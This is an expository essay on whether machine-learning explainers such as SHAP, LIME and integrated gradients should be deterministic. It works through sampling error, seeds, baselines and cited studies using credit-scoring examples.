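# Should the tools we use to explain a model be deterministic?

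## What explanation tools compute and where chance enters

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read directly, and they use other programs, called explainers, to explain what those models do. An explainer takes a model and one or more inputs and returns an explanation. This is often an attribution, which gives each feature of the input (an applicant's savings, a word in a sentence, a patch of an image) a number for its influence on the output. Many explainers use random numbers, so two runs on the same model and input can produce explanations with different causes.

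*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused loan applicant called Alice. The model, a neural network trained on a German dataset of past borrowers, put the probability that she was a bad risk at 0.94. One run of the explainer ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important features. Another run, with the same model and application, ranked three different features highest (savings, checking account and credit history). If Alice wants a loan next year, she would ask for a smaller, shorter one based on the first list, but build up her savings based on the second. Her case is not typical. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four runs out of five.

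An explainer is deterministic if it makes no random draws, so its answer depends only on the model, the input and the settings. Some people think explainers should be deterministic, because anyone who receives or checks an explanation should get the same answer every time. Others, including Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, would keep the random draws and publish the size of the error they cause. A third group, including Hwang and colleagues, would report the whole distribution of explanations. Some of this group's methods, such as dropout and variational methods, are designed to generate that distribution.

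The same dispute has arisen over the tools safety researchers use to study language models, such as searches for circuits (small parts of a network said to carry out one behaviour) and sparse autoencoders (separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few readable features). The mechanics are easier to see in older, simpler explanation tools.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a profit fairly among players who had earned it together. In his method, the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in profit when they join. A player's share is their average credit over every possible order of joining. When the method is used to explain a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the profit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) presents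 the calculation as an average over orderings.

Take a model with three features, payment history, savings and loan size, and an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a request for a large loan. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model predicts these probabilities of default when it knows only some of the features:

| Features known | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
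| none | 0.30 |
| payment history | 0.20 |
| savings | 0.40 |
| loan size | 0.50 |
| payment history, savings | 0.30 |
| payment history, loan size | 0.40 |
| savings, loan size | 0.70 |
| all three | 0.60 |

If payment history arrives first, the prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so it gets −0.10. If savings comes next, the prediction rises to 0.30, which is +0.10 for savings, and loan size gets the remaining +0.30. The six possible orders give:

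| Order of arrival | Payment history | Savings | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| history, savings, size | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| history, size, savings | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| savings, history, size | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| savings, size, history | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| size, history, savings | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| size, savings, history | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| **average** | **−0.10** | **+0.15** | **+0.25** |

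The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.30, the distance from the starting prediction of 0.30 to the final one of 0.60. In general, for $d$ features and a function $v(S)$ that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

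where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

The Shapley formula is respected largely because of a uniqueness proof. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered all explanations that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up. They showed that only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof assumes a fixed rule for what "missing" means, and that rule causes many problems.

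Nothing in the calculation so far is random. But the formula needs the model's output for every subset of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, which is 8 for three features and 65,536 for the 16 in Alice's application. Most tools that work on any model therefore evaluate only a random selection. Suppose a program used only two of the six orderings above. If it drew the first and third rows, loan size would get 0.30 and savings 0.10. If it drew the second and fifth, both would get 0.20. The exact Shapley value is the target quantity here, the one the explainer is meant to compute (statisticians call it the estimand). The sampling error is the difference between that value and an estimate from a finite number of draws.

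### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also supplied the approximation behind much of the later argument. SHAP is the name of their framework and of the software built on it; KernelSHAP is a version that works on any model, because it needs only to feed in inputs and read off outputs. It replaces the average over orderings with a regression. Each subset of features becomes a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown), the model's output for that subset is the value to predict, and the program fits a linear formula with one coefficient per feature. A subset $S$ counts in the fit with weight

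$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and the formula must match the model exactly when no feature is known and when all are. Under those weights the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values themselves. In the three-feature example each of the six subsets between "none" and "all three" has weight 1/3, and the fit returns −0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 again. With 16 features the weights are far from equal: a subset of one feature, or of fifteen, counts some 3,400 times as much as a subset of eight.

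Chance enters in two places, the first of which is the choice of subsets. Covert and Lee (2020) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP* that an exact fit would need all $2^d$ subsets, so the program draws a limited number, favouring those with high weight, and fits the formula only to those. SHAP's documentation gives a default of 2,048 plus twice the number of features, which for 16 features is 2,080 of 65,536 subsets. When Covert and Lee explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times, the error was almost entirely variance rather than bias. The runs scattered around the right answer, so drawing more subsets can reduce the error.

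The other place chance enters is the background data, the examples whose values stand in for features treated as absent. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so to find the output when savings is unknown, KernelSHAP keeps the applicant's payment history and loan size, fills in the savings of other people, and averages the model's outputs. Suppose that in the example above, a background person with large savings brings the prediction to 0.30 and one with small savings brings it to 0.50. With equal numbers of each, the average is the 0.40 in the table. If the program happens to draw three large savers and one small one, the average is 0.35, and the applicant's low savings seem to add 0.25 at the last step instead of 0.20, even though the model and the application are unchanged.

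ModelOriented, which publishes a KernelSHAP tool for the programming language R, says the background typically has 50 to 500 rows. If the user supplies no background, the tool draws these rows at random from a large enough table. Hwang and colleagues used 100 rows and up to 1,024 subsets for Alice, so a single explanation could require running about 100,000 hybrid applications through the model. Using all 65,536 subsets and all 790 training rows would require about 52 million.

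Changing the background rows can change the quantity being estimated as well as the error. If the stated background is the whole training set, a draw of 100 rows estimates the answer for the whole set, with some sampling error. If someone declares those 100 rows to be the background, the answer for them is exact by definition, and another 100 rows define a different quantity. Hwang and colleagues make this point, and it means that the phrase "the true Shapley value" is incomplete unless the background is specified.

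### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) came a year before SHAP. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. To explain why a classifier put an email in a certain category, LIME makes many copies of the email with words removed, picking at random how many words to keep in each copy and then which ones. It runs each copy through the classifier and records the output. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. LIME then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a handful of words. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of removing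 words.

Slack and colleagues write LIME and KernelSHAP as one equation. Both look for the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\,[f(z)-\phi^{T}z]^2\,\pi_x(z)$$

where $f$ is the model, $z$ runs over the altered inputs and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of each. The main difference is the weight. KernelSHAP takes it from game theory, while LIME's designers chose a distance that seemed sensible.

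LIME's randomness comes from the perturbed inputs it generates. By default, the software generates 5,000 of them for a table row and 1,000 for an image, and it doesn't fix a random seed unless the user sets one. For tables, it draws numerical values around the training data's average unless the user chooses to center them on the input.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the sampling to do little harm because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that it still leaves statistical uncertainty in the result. The weighting seems to keep distant samples from distorting the fit, but it also leaves fewer samples that count, which makes the fit vary more from run to run. Drawing more samples also can't remove the error that arises when the model curves sharply near the input, because even the best straight line describes such a curve badly.

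### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model, in particular to its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes a little. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The procedure then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that feature has travelled:

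$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The method uses no random draws, so it fits the definition of a deterministic explainer.

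A deterministic explanation still depends on the choice of method and baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and its input is 1 and 3. With a baseline of 0 and 0, the first number is smaller all the way along the line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and the second number nothing. The Shapley value, with the same baseline, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that it is "somewhat subjective" which answer to prefer. If the baseline is 0.5 and 0 instead, the second number is smaller for the first fifth of the line and the first number is smaller after that. Integrated gradients then gives 0.4 to the first number and 0.6 to the second, so the number with more credit has changed even though nothing in the calculation is random.

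The number of steps also affects the attributions. With that second baseline and only two steps, halfway along the line and at its end, the sum misses the first fifth of the line and assigns 0.5 to the first number and zero to the second. The error is detectable because the attributions add up to 0.5, while the model's outputs at the baseline and the input differ by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking for this mismatch and using more steps if there is one. No comparable check exists for the choice of baseline, because with enough steps the attributions for any baseline add up to the corresponding difference in outputs.

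*IG2* (2024), which proposes a variant of the method, notes that there is no consensus on the best baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains that the formula gives more weight to features that lie far from the baseline. A black pixel therefore gets no credit when the baseline is a black image, however much the model relies on it. Software often supplies a default baseline. Captum, a library of explainers for neural networks, uses all zeros if the user names none, and its documentation for *Integrated Gradients* lists 50 steps as the default. A user can also reintroduce chance by choosing an image of random noise as the baseline or by averaging over baselines drawn from the training data.

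### Five sources of variation

Two explanations of the same decision can differ for five reasons, and saying that an explainer "varies" isn't very informative without specifying which reason applies.

The explainer's seed is a number that fixes the program's sequence of random draws, so the same seed in the same software and hardware normally repeats the run. The seed determines which feature subsets and background rows KernelSHAP draws and which perturbed inputs LIME makes. It has no effect on integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, which makes no random draws. A seed may also fail to control some of the draws it is meant to fix. Hwang and colleagues set a seed for the background rows but report that KernelSHAP's own seed for subsets has no effect when the tool draws only some of them. With 16 features it draws only some, so Alice's runs combine chance in the choice of subsets with chance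 in the choice of background rows.

Chance enters before any explainer runs, through the model's training seed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) isolates this effect by training 200 versions of a language model on the same classification task and changing only the seed, which set the order of the training examples, the starting values of the final layer and the units switched off at random during training. The researchers kept versions of equal accuracy and texts that all of these versions labelled the same way. They then explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic explainer that passes the output score back through the network to the words. Any differences between the explanations of a text therefore come from the models, which have learned different ways to reach the same label.

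The data used for the explanation can also change, for instance when a bank replaces last year's applicants with this year's as the background data. This differs from a new random draw from the same pool, which the explainer's seed controls. Taking more draws makes two runs on the same pool agree more closely, but it doesn't remove differences caused by changing the pool.

Settings are whatever the user chooses or the software sets by default, such as the number of subsets, the kernel width, the baseline and the step count. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them. One of the most important settings is the rule for absent features. KernelSHAP usually fills them in from the background data without regard to the remaining features, which can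 produce an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two rules agree only when the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in loan data.

The last source of chance is the hardware and the software that runs on it. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and a different order of addition can change the final digits. There is little evidence specific to explainers, but researchers in related areas take the problem seriously. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, fixed the seeds in three software libraries, used deterministic graphics routines where these existed, and logged every library version. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) describes variation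 caused by software in a tool that explains why a conclusion holds for one item in a logical database and not for another. The tool's output varied even with the seed set to 0, because the programming language's standard way of storing a set returns elements in no guaranteed order. The developers decided against using sorted sets, which would have fixed this, because they would have slowed the program considerably.

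### Repeatability, reproducibility, stability and faithfulness

Writers on explanation use these four words loosely, and some of the disagreement over determinism comes from people who want different ones.

Repeatability means that the same party, using the same tool, settings and model, gets the same result again. A bank analyst who fixes the seed in LIME and reruns it on the same computer should see the same list of features. This is a weak property, because a different seed might produce a different list that is just as repeatable.

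Reproducibility also requires that another party, working from the written record, reach the same conclusion. Suppose the analyst's file reads "KernelSHAP, default settings" and a regulator tries to redo the work two years later. The default rule for selecting features changed in version 0.47.0 of SHAP, and the tool now keeps only ten. For an application with 16 features, the regulator could get zero for six features that the analyst had reported as nonzero, even though neither made a mistake. A version number in the file would have resolved the discrepancy.

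Stability means that the explanation changes little under a stated change of seed, data, settings or input. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) generated realistic near-copies of each case and found that small differences in input could greatly shift the importance of features. Slack and colleagues call an explainer "inconsistent" when reruns on one input differ and "unstable" when tiny changes to the input alter the explanation. A deterministic explainer gives the same explanation on every rerun, so it cannot be inconsistent in this sense, but it may well be unstable. This is why the definition of stability refers to a stated change.

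An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does. An explainer can give consistent results without being faithful. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, an explainer that reports the plain gradient returns zero on every run, on every machine, and for every nearby input, because the curve is flat there. Yet the feature accounts for the entire rise in the model's output.

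Researchers often compare two explanations by looking only at the top of each list, as a loan applicant would. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap is the number of features that two top-$k$ lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one run's top three are savings, credit amount and duration, and another's are savings, credit amount and credit history, the lists share two of four features, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Two lists of three have an overlap of 1 if they share all three features, 0.5 if they share two, 0.2 if they share one, and 0 if they share none, as with Alice's two lists. Hwang and colleagues report the distance, which is one minus the overlap.

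The measure ignores the order within each list and the size of the attributions, so it can make a swap between two nearly equal features look like a large change. Some of the changes in Alice's explanation were swaps of this kind. Over five runs, the median attribution was 0.055 for savings, 0.050 for the checking account and 0.042 for credit amount, close enough for a little noise to reorder them. But near-ties do not explain the changes in existing credit lines, which had a median of 0.004, reached 0.084, and moved between eleventh place and second.

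## The case for tools that always give the same answer

The network that rated Alice a bad risk outputs 0.94 every time it receives her application. Once the bank specifies a background and a rule for absent features, only one set of Shapley values fits that output. People who want deterministic explainers argue that the bank made one decision, so it should be able to give one explanation, and that a tool that returns two different explanations has added something that was not in the model.

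In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a forest of 500 decision trees and a single case from a breast cancer dataset, and the explanation kept changing. They argue that a procedure's usefulness is in question if it gives different results on the same model and case. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for assessing explanation tools, Sokol and Flach (2020) list "same inputs, same explanation" among their safety requirements. They also want the explanation of a case to stay comparable when developers retrain the model on the same data. No explainer can guarantee that, because retrained models can reach the same label in different ways.

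Much of the early motivation came from medicine. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) wrote about software that helps doctors make diagnoses, and expected doctors to lose trust in a model whose stated reasons changed between runs. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) call unambiguous explanations a key requirement and mention the legal issues around medical decisions. Both papers assume that changing explanations reduce trust, but neither tests this on clinicians.

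The argument matters most when someone contests a decision. Suppose Alice appeals, arguing that the credit amount and the loan duration should not count against her. A reviewer at the bank reruns the tool and instead gets savings, checking account and credit history. Her appeal now addresses reasons the bank no longer gives, although nobody there has changed anything. Hwang and colleagues ask which list she should trust and act on. A defender of determinism would answer that the bank should never have had two lists.

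The bank could meet part of this need by keeping a copy of the list it sent Alice. The copy would prove what the bank told her, but it would not let the reviewer or an ombudsman repeat the analysis and get the same reasons. Even a repeatable explanation won't help Alice if it cites loan duration when the model relied mostly on her savings, because she would gain nothing by winning the argument about duration. An appeal needs an explanation that is faithful to the model as well as repeatable, and a deterministic tool can be repeatable without being faithful.

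Developers have a related reason to want repeatable explanations. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) studies programs that decide whether two records, such as two shop listings, describe the same thing. When developers change such a program and the explanations change too, Barlaug wants them to be confident that most of the difference comes from the program, not the explainer. But LEMON draws random samples, and Barlaug asks only for enough of them that different seeds give similar explanations. This argument therefore supports tools with a small sampling error about as well as it supports deterministic ones.

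An explanation is harder to check if it can't be reproduced exactly. When an auditor recomputes one and gets a different list, the cause may be an altered file, a different version of the model or randomness in the tool. A deterministic tool rules out the last of these, so any discrepancy is worth investigating.

### Fixing the seed

The easiest way to get the same answer twice is to fix the random seed, which usually takes one line of code. This repeats the same random draw but doesn't make it more accurate.

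The three-feature loan model has six possible orderings, so a program that uses two different ones can draw any of 15 pairs. Nine of the pairs give loan size its exact value of 0.25. Three give it 0.30, and three give it 0.20, which ties it with savings. Fixing the seed determines which pair the program uses, but the output doesn't show whether that pair gives the exact value. A bank whose seed selects one of the 0.30 pairs would report 0.30 to this applicant on every run, and its analysts might mistake the agreement between runs for accuracy.

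A fixed seed serves Barlaug's purpose well. If a developer explains the old and new versions of a model with the same seed, the tool tests both on the same altered inputs, so any change in the explanation must come from the model. The size of the change is only an estimate, because another seed might have produced a larger or smaller one.

Fixing the seed makes an explainer repeatable but not deterministic, and only if the seed controls every random draw. In KernelSHAP it doesn't always, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that it does in Permutation SHAP, a variant that works through orderings of the features. Whoever picks the seed also has some choice over the explanation, which matters when that person has a stake in it.

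### Exact computation

An explainer that computes the target quantity exactly doesn't need a random seed. When a model has few features, a program can go through every subset of them. One of the credit datasets that Hwang and colleagues used has 10 features, so they could evaluate all 1,024 subsets, and they computed reference values with all 36,000 training rows as the background. That takes about 37 million hybrid applications for each real application, and every additional feature doubles the number.

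TreeSHAP is a shortcut for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. In an invented example, the tree first tests whether savings are low. If they are not, it outputs a risk of 0.10. If they are, it tests whether the loan is large, and outputs 0.60 if so and 0.30 if not. The applicant has low savings and wants a large loan, and the one background person has high savings and a small loan.

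TreeSHAP doesn't need to build every hybrid of these two people. It can go through the leaves and note whose values a hybrid needs in order to reach each one. If a leaf requires $a$ features from the applicant and $b$ from the background person, then each of the $a$ features gains the leaf's output multiplied by

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features loses the output multiplied by

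$$\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

The 0.60 leaf requires both features to come from the applicant, so each gains 0.30. The 0.30 leaf requires the applicant's savings and the other person's loan size, so savings gains 0.15 and loan size loses 0.15. The 0.10 leaf requires only the other person's savings, so savings loses 0.10. The totals are 0.35 for savings and 0.15 for loan size, which are the exact Shapley values. If the application had fourteen more features, they would get zero without any extra work, because the tree doesn't use them. The program averages these values over the background rows and adds them up over the trees. The work grows with the number of leaves, trees and rows, and no longer doubles with every feature.

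TreeSHAP can compute exact values because it works only on tree models, so it cannot explain Alice's neural network. In many boosted-tree classifiers, the trees add up to the logarithm of the odds rather than a probability, so the exact values are on that scale. The user must also still choose how to treat absent features, and the choice can change the values. TreeSHAP can fill them in from background rows, as above, or follow both branches of a question about an absent feature and weight each branch by how many training examples took it.

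Another reason Hwang and colleagues avoided model-specific tools is that developers often split a category such as credit history into several yes-or-no columns before training. An explainer that works on those columns breaks one understandable feature into pieces. It may also fill in the columns separately, creating an applicant with two credit histories at once.

### Training data instead of random neighbours

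Zafar and Khan's tool, DLIME, keeps LIME's linear formula but replaces its random neighbours with a cluster of training examples. It starts with every training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. It then cuts the tree where the gap between merges is largest to get the final clusters (two in all of Zafar and Khan's datasets). To explain a new patient's result, DLIME finds the most similar training example and fits the linear formula to the model's outputs for every member of that example's cluster.

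Zafar and Khan compared DLIME with LIME on breast cancer, liver and hepatitis data, using a random forest and a small neural network for each. In each case, they picked one test patient at random and ran both tools ten times. The average Jaccard distance between LIME's feature lists was 9% to 18% for the forests and 39% to 58% for the networks. For DLIME it was always zero, which was certain in advance because DLIME draws nothing at random. The experiment did not measure whether the repeated explanation was any good.

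One reason to doubt DLIME is that it has only the patients in the file to work with, while LIME makes 5,000 artificial neighbours. The hepatitis data had 80 complete records, and 64 were used for training. DLIME therefore had an average of 32 patients per cluster to fit a formula that could use about 20 features. Zafar and Khan concede that the size of a dataset may affect accuracy. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training examples are sparse.

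In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network on eight datasets and scored each tool by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's nearby outputs that the explanation's formula reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a constant. DLIME's explanations agreed perfectly between runs on all eight datasets. Its $R^2$ appears below, next to the scores for ordinary LIME and the paper's proposed variant, which replaces LIME's linear formula with a flexible kind of decision tree.

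| Dataset | LIME | DLIME | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.435 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.410 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.260 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.751 | 0.713 |

On California housing, DLIME returned the same explanation every time and reproduced about a quarter of the variation. It scored lowest of the eleven LIME variants compared on that dataset, on breast cancer and on diabetes. But determinism is probably not the main cause, since DLIME beat ordinary LIME on four datasets and lost on the other four. Both did badly on California housing, where the flexible tree did very well, so fitting a straight line seems to have reduced accuracy more than the lack of random samples did.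 Sparse data can't fully explain the low score either, since California housing has 20,640 rows.

The same experiments also suggest that DLIME had little instability to fix, since ordinary LIME scored between 0.980 and 0.999 for agreement between runs. However, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared whole lists of coefficients, while Zafar and Khan compared which features appeared in the list, a measure more sensitive to small changes.

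### Filling in the subsets in order

KernelSHAP samples feature subsets at random because evaluating all of them would take too much computation. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) proposes going through them in a fixed order instead, starting with those that have the most weight in the regression. Its tool, ST-SHAP, sorts the subsets into layers and completes each layer before starting the next. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature known or one unknown, layer 2 contains those with two known or two unknown, and so on.

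The table below shows the layers for a model with 15 features. The last column, calculated from KernelSHAP's weights, is each layer's share of the total weight in a full regression.

| Layer | Features known | Subsets | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 14 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 or 13 | 2 × 105 = 210 | 18% |
| 3 | 3 or 12 | 910 | 13% |
| 4 | 4 or 11 | 2,730 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 or 10 | 6,006 | 9% |
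| 6 | 6 or 9 | 10,010 | 9% |
| 7 | 7 or 8 | 12,870 | 8% |

With a budget of 1,200 subsets, KernelSHAP completes the first two layers and then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining 32,526. The budget would also cover layer 3, but KernelSHAP completes a layer only when the layer carries enough weight. ST-SHAP does complete layer 3 and draws the last 50 subsets from layer 4, so its choice of subsets is still partly random. A budget of 240 exactly fills layers 1 and 2, so every run uses the same 240 subsets out of 32,766 (leaving aside the two in which every feature is known or none is). Those 240 are less than 1% of the subsets but carry about half of the weight.

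With 240 subsets, the program never looks at the model's output when between three and twelve features are known, so it misses any effect that shows up only there. Combinations of features also distort the result. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three particular features are all known and 0 otherwise, and ignores the other twelve. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the three and zero for the rest. Solving the regression with layers 1 and 2 gives each of the three 0.436 and each of the other twelve −0.026. The ranking is right, but every run wrongly shows the twelve irrelevant features counting slightly against the outcome. Adding layer 3, which brings the total to 1,150 subsets, only lowers 0.436 to 0.409.

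Kelodjou and colleagues tested ST-SHAP on eight datasets. They picked ten cases from each dataset and explained each case 20 times, listing four features each time. They measured agreement with a strict form of Jaccard overlap, the number of features in all 20 lists divided by the number in at least one. In an example using data on dried beans, KernelSHAP with 200 subsets scored 0.74. ST-SHAP scored 1.0 whenever the number of subsets was set to complete a layer, and it usually scored higher than KernelSHAP at other settings too. Completing layers takes many more subsets as the number of features grows. For a spam dataset with 57 features, the first three layers take 61,826 subsets.

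They found that ST-SHAP's formula matched the model about as accurately as KernelSHAP's. But they scored each formula on the same subsets they had used to fit it, which favours small budgets. The score tended to fall as the budget grew, because larger budgets brought in more varied subsets, which are harder to match with a linear formula.

A comparison with exact values is more informative, and Kelodjou and colleagues made one for layer 1 on its own. Here the regression has a simple solution. Each feature gets the average of two numbers, its effect when it arrives first and its effect when it arrives last:

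$$\tilde\phi_j=\tfrac12\big[v(\{j\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\big]$$

The program then adds the same amount to every feature so that the total is correct. In the loan example, savings adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes last, which gives 0.15, the exact value. Layer 1 contains every subset when there are three features, but with more features the method leaves out the effect a feature has in the middle of the order.

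How much this matters depends on the model. On Boston house prices, the layer 1 scores explained at least 98% of the variation in the exact values for all three types of model in the comparison. On credit-card defaults with a random forest, the average $R^2$ over ten cases was 0.02, barely better than giving every feature the same score. The rankings were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.64 in that case and up to 1.0 elsewhere. Kelodjou and colleagues conclude that layer 1 is an appealing choice for very large datasets, and it can be up to ten times as fast as KernelSHAP with its usual number of samples. For the credit-card forest it looks like a poor choice, especially as TreeSHAP can explain a random forest exactly.

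### An early comparison on text detectors

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared random and deterministic explainers on three programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The explainers were LIME, a version of SHAP for text, and Anchor, which looks for a few words whose presence is enough to make the detector's verdict likely. The detectors date from 2019 to 2023 and are old now, but the results show how far reruns could disagree.

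Schoenegger and colleagues explained each verdict five times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. LIME scored 0.136 and Anchor 0.160. The small number of altered texts probably contributed to these low scores. LIME used 1,000 per explanation, or 500 for the slowest detector, and Anchor used at most 200 for each candidate rule.

The SHAP version groups the words of a text by a fixed rule and divides the credit among the groups, so it makes no random draws. Repeated runs agreed perfectly on two of the detectors. But a deterministic explainer gives repeatable results only if the model does too, and the third detector was random and could score the same text differently each time. This lowered the average alpha over all three to 0.695, which implies an alpha of about 0.09 for the third.

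SHAP also did best at picking out words from the passages that should have driven the verdict, while LIME did no better than random scores. Determinism alone can't explain this, since the tools differ in many other ways. Repeatable explanations also didn't clearly help the 36 people in an accompanying study. Those who saw SHAP's explanations went from correctly predicting 76% of a detector's verdicts to 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who saw LIME's fell from 74% to 64%, though they rated their explanations the most useful.

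### Repeatedly wrong

The main objection to determinism is that a deterministic tool can give the same wrong answer every time. Kelodjou and colleagues accept this and write that stable explanations with low fidelity are as useless as unstable ones. A developer can even make a tool more repeatable by making it less accurate. In a simple one-feature example, Visani and colleagues found that widening LIME's kernel made runs agree more closely but made the formula fit the model less well. Summarising the background data with K-Means clustering also makes SHAP's runs agree, but it changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

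Defenders of determinism can reply that people can at least find and correct a fixed error. In the example with 15 features, anyone who uses the same settings will get 0.436 for the three important features. A reviewer can fill the next layer, see the figure move to 0.409 and conclude that 240 subsets were too few. The bank can then recompute every explanation it made with those settings, because they all left out the same subsets. With a random tool, a reviewer who gets a different figure must first work out whether the method is flawed or the tool just drew different subsets.

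This reply works well for ST-SHAP, where more computation leads to the exact answer, and for integrated gradients, where a mismatch in the total shows that the user took too few steps. It works less well for DLIME, which cannot produce more patients where the data is sparse. With a fixed seed, the obvious way to find the error is to try other seeds and see how much the answers vary.

The reply also assumes that someone checks for errors. Anyone who runs a random tool twice is likely to notice a large sampling error. A deterministic tool with an equally large error gives the same answer both times, and a user who knows nothing about layers or clusters has no reason to suspect a problem.

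## The case for sampling with a measured error

Users of a random tool can estimate the size of its error from the same draws that cause it, a check that a deterministic tool lacks. People who favour sampling agree with the defenders of determinism that there is one right answer, but exact computation is often impossible (50 features have about a million billion subsets), so the tool has to approximate. They prefer a random approximation because they can estimate its error, even though a deterministic one would be repeatable.

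The earlier model with 15 features outputs 1 only when three particular features are all known. The fixed set of 240 subsets gave each of the three 0.436 instead of 0.333, an error of 0.103, and nothing in the output revealed it. A sampler could use about the same number of model runs on random orderings. Each ordering takes 14 runs, so 17 orderings take 238. In each ordering, the last of the three features to arrive gets a credit of 1 and every other feature gets 0. If one of the three arrives last in six of the 17 orderings, its estimate is 6/17, or 0.35. The spread of the 17 credits gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.58. Intervals computed this way contain the target quantity in about 95% of samples.

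This estimate happens to be close, but the typical error with 17 orderings is 0.114, slightly larger than the fixed method's error. The sampler's advantage is that anyone who sees the interval knows the estimate is rough.

### Four times the draws for half the error

Statisticians call the typical size of a sampling error the standard error. For the average of $n$ independent draws it is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

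where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single draw. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.47:

| Random orderings | Model runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 238 | 0.114 |
| 68 | 952 | 0.057 |
| 272 | 3,808 | 0.029 |
| 1,088 | 15,232 | 0.014 |

A standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,200 orderings and 31,000 model runs, nearly as many as the 32,768 runs that give the exact answer. With 15 features, then, sampling saves work only for users who can tolerate a moderate error. The standard error doesn't depend on how many subsets exist, so 2,200 orderings would still be enough if the same model had 50 features. They would take about 109,000 runs, while computing the exact answer from every subset would be infeasible.

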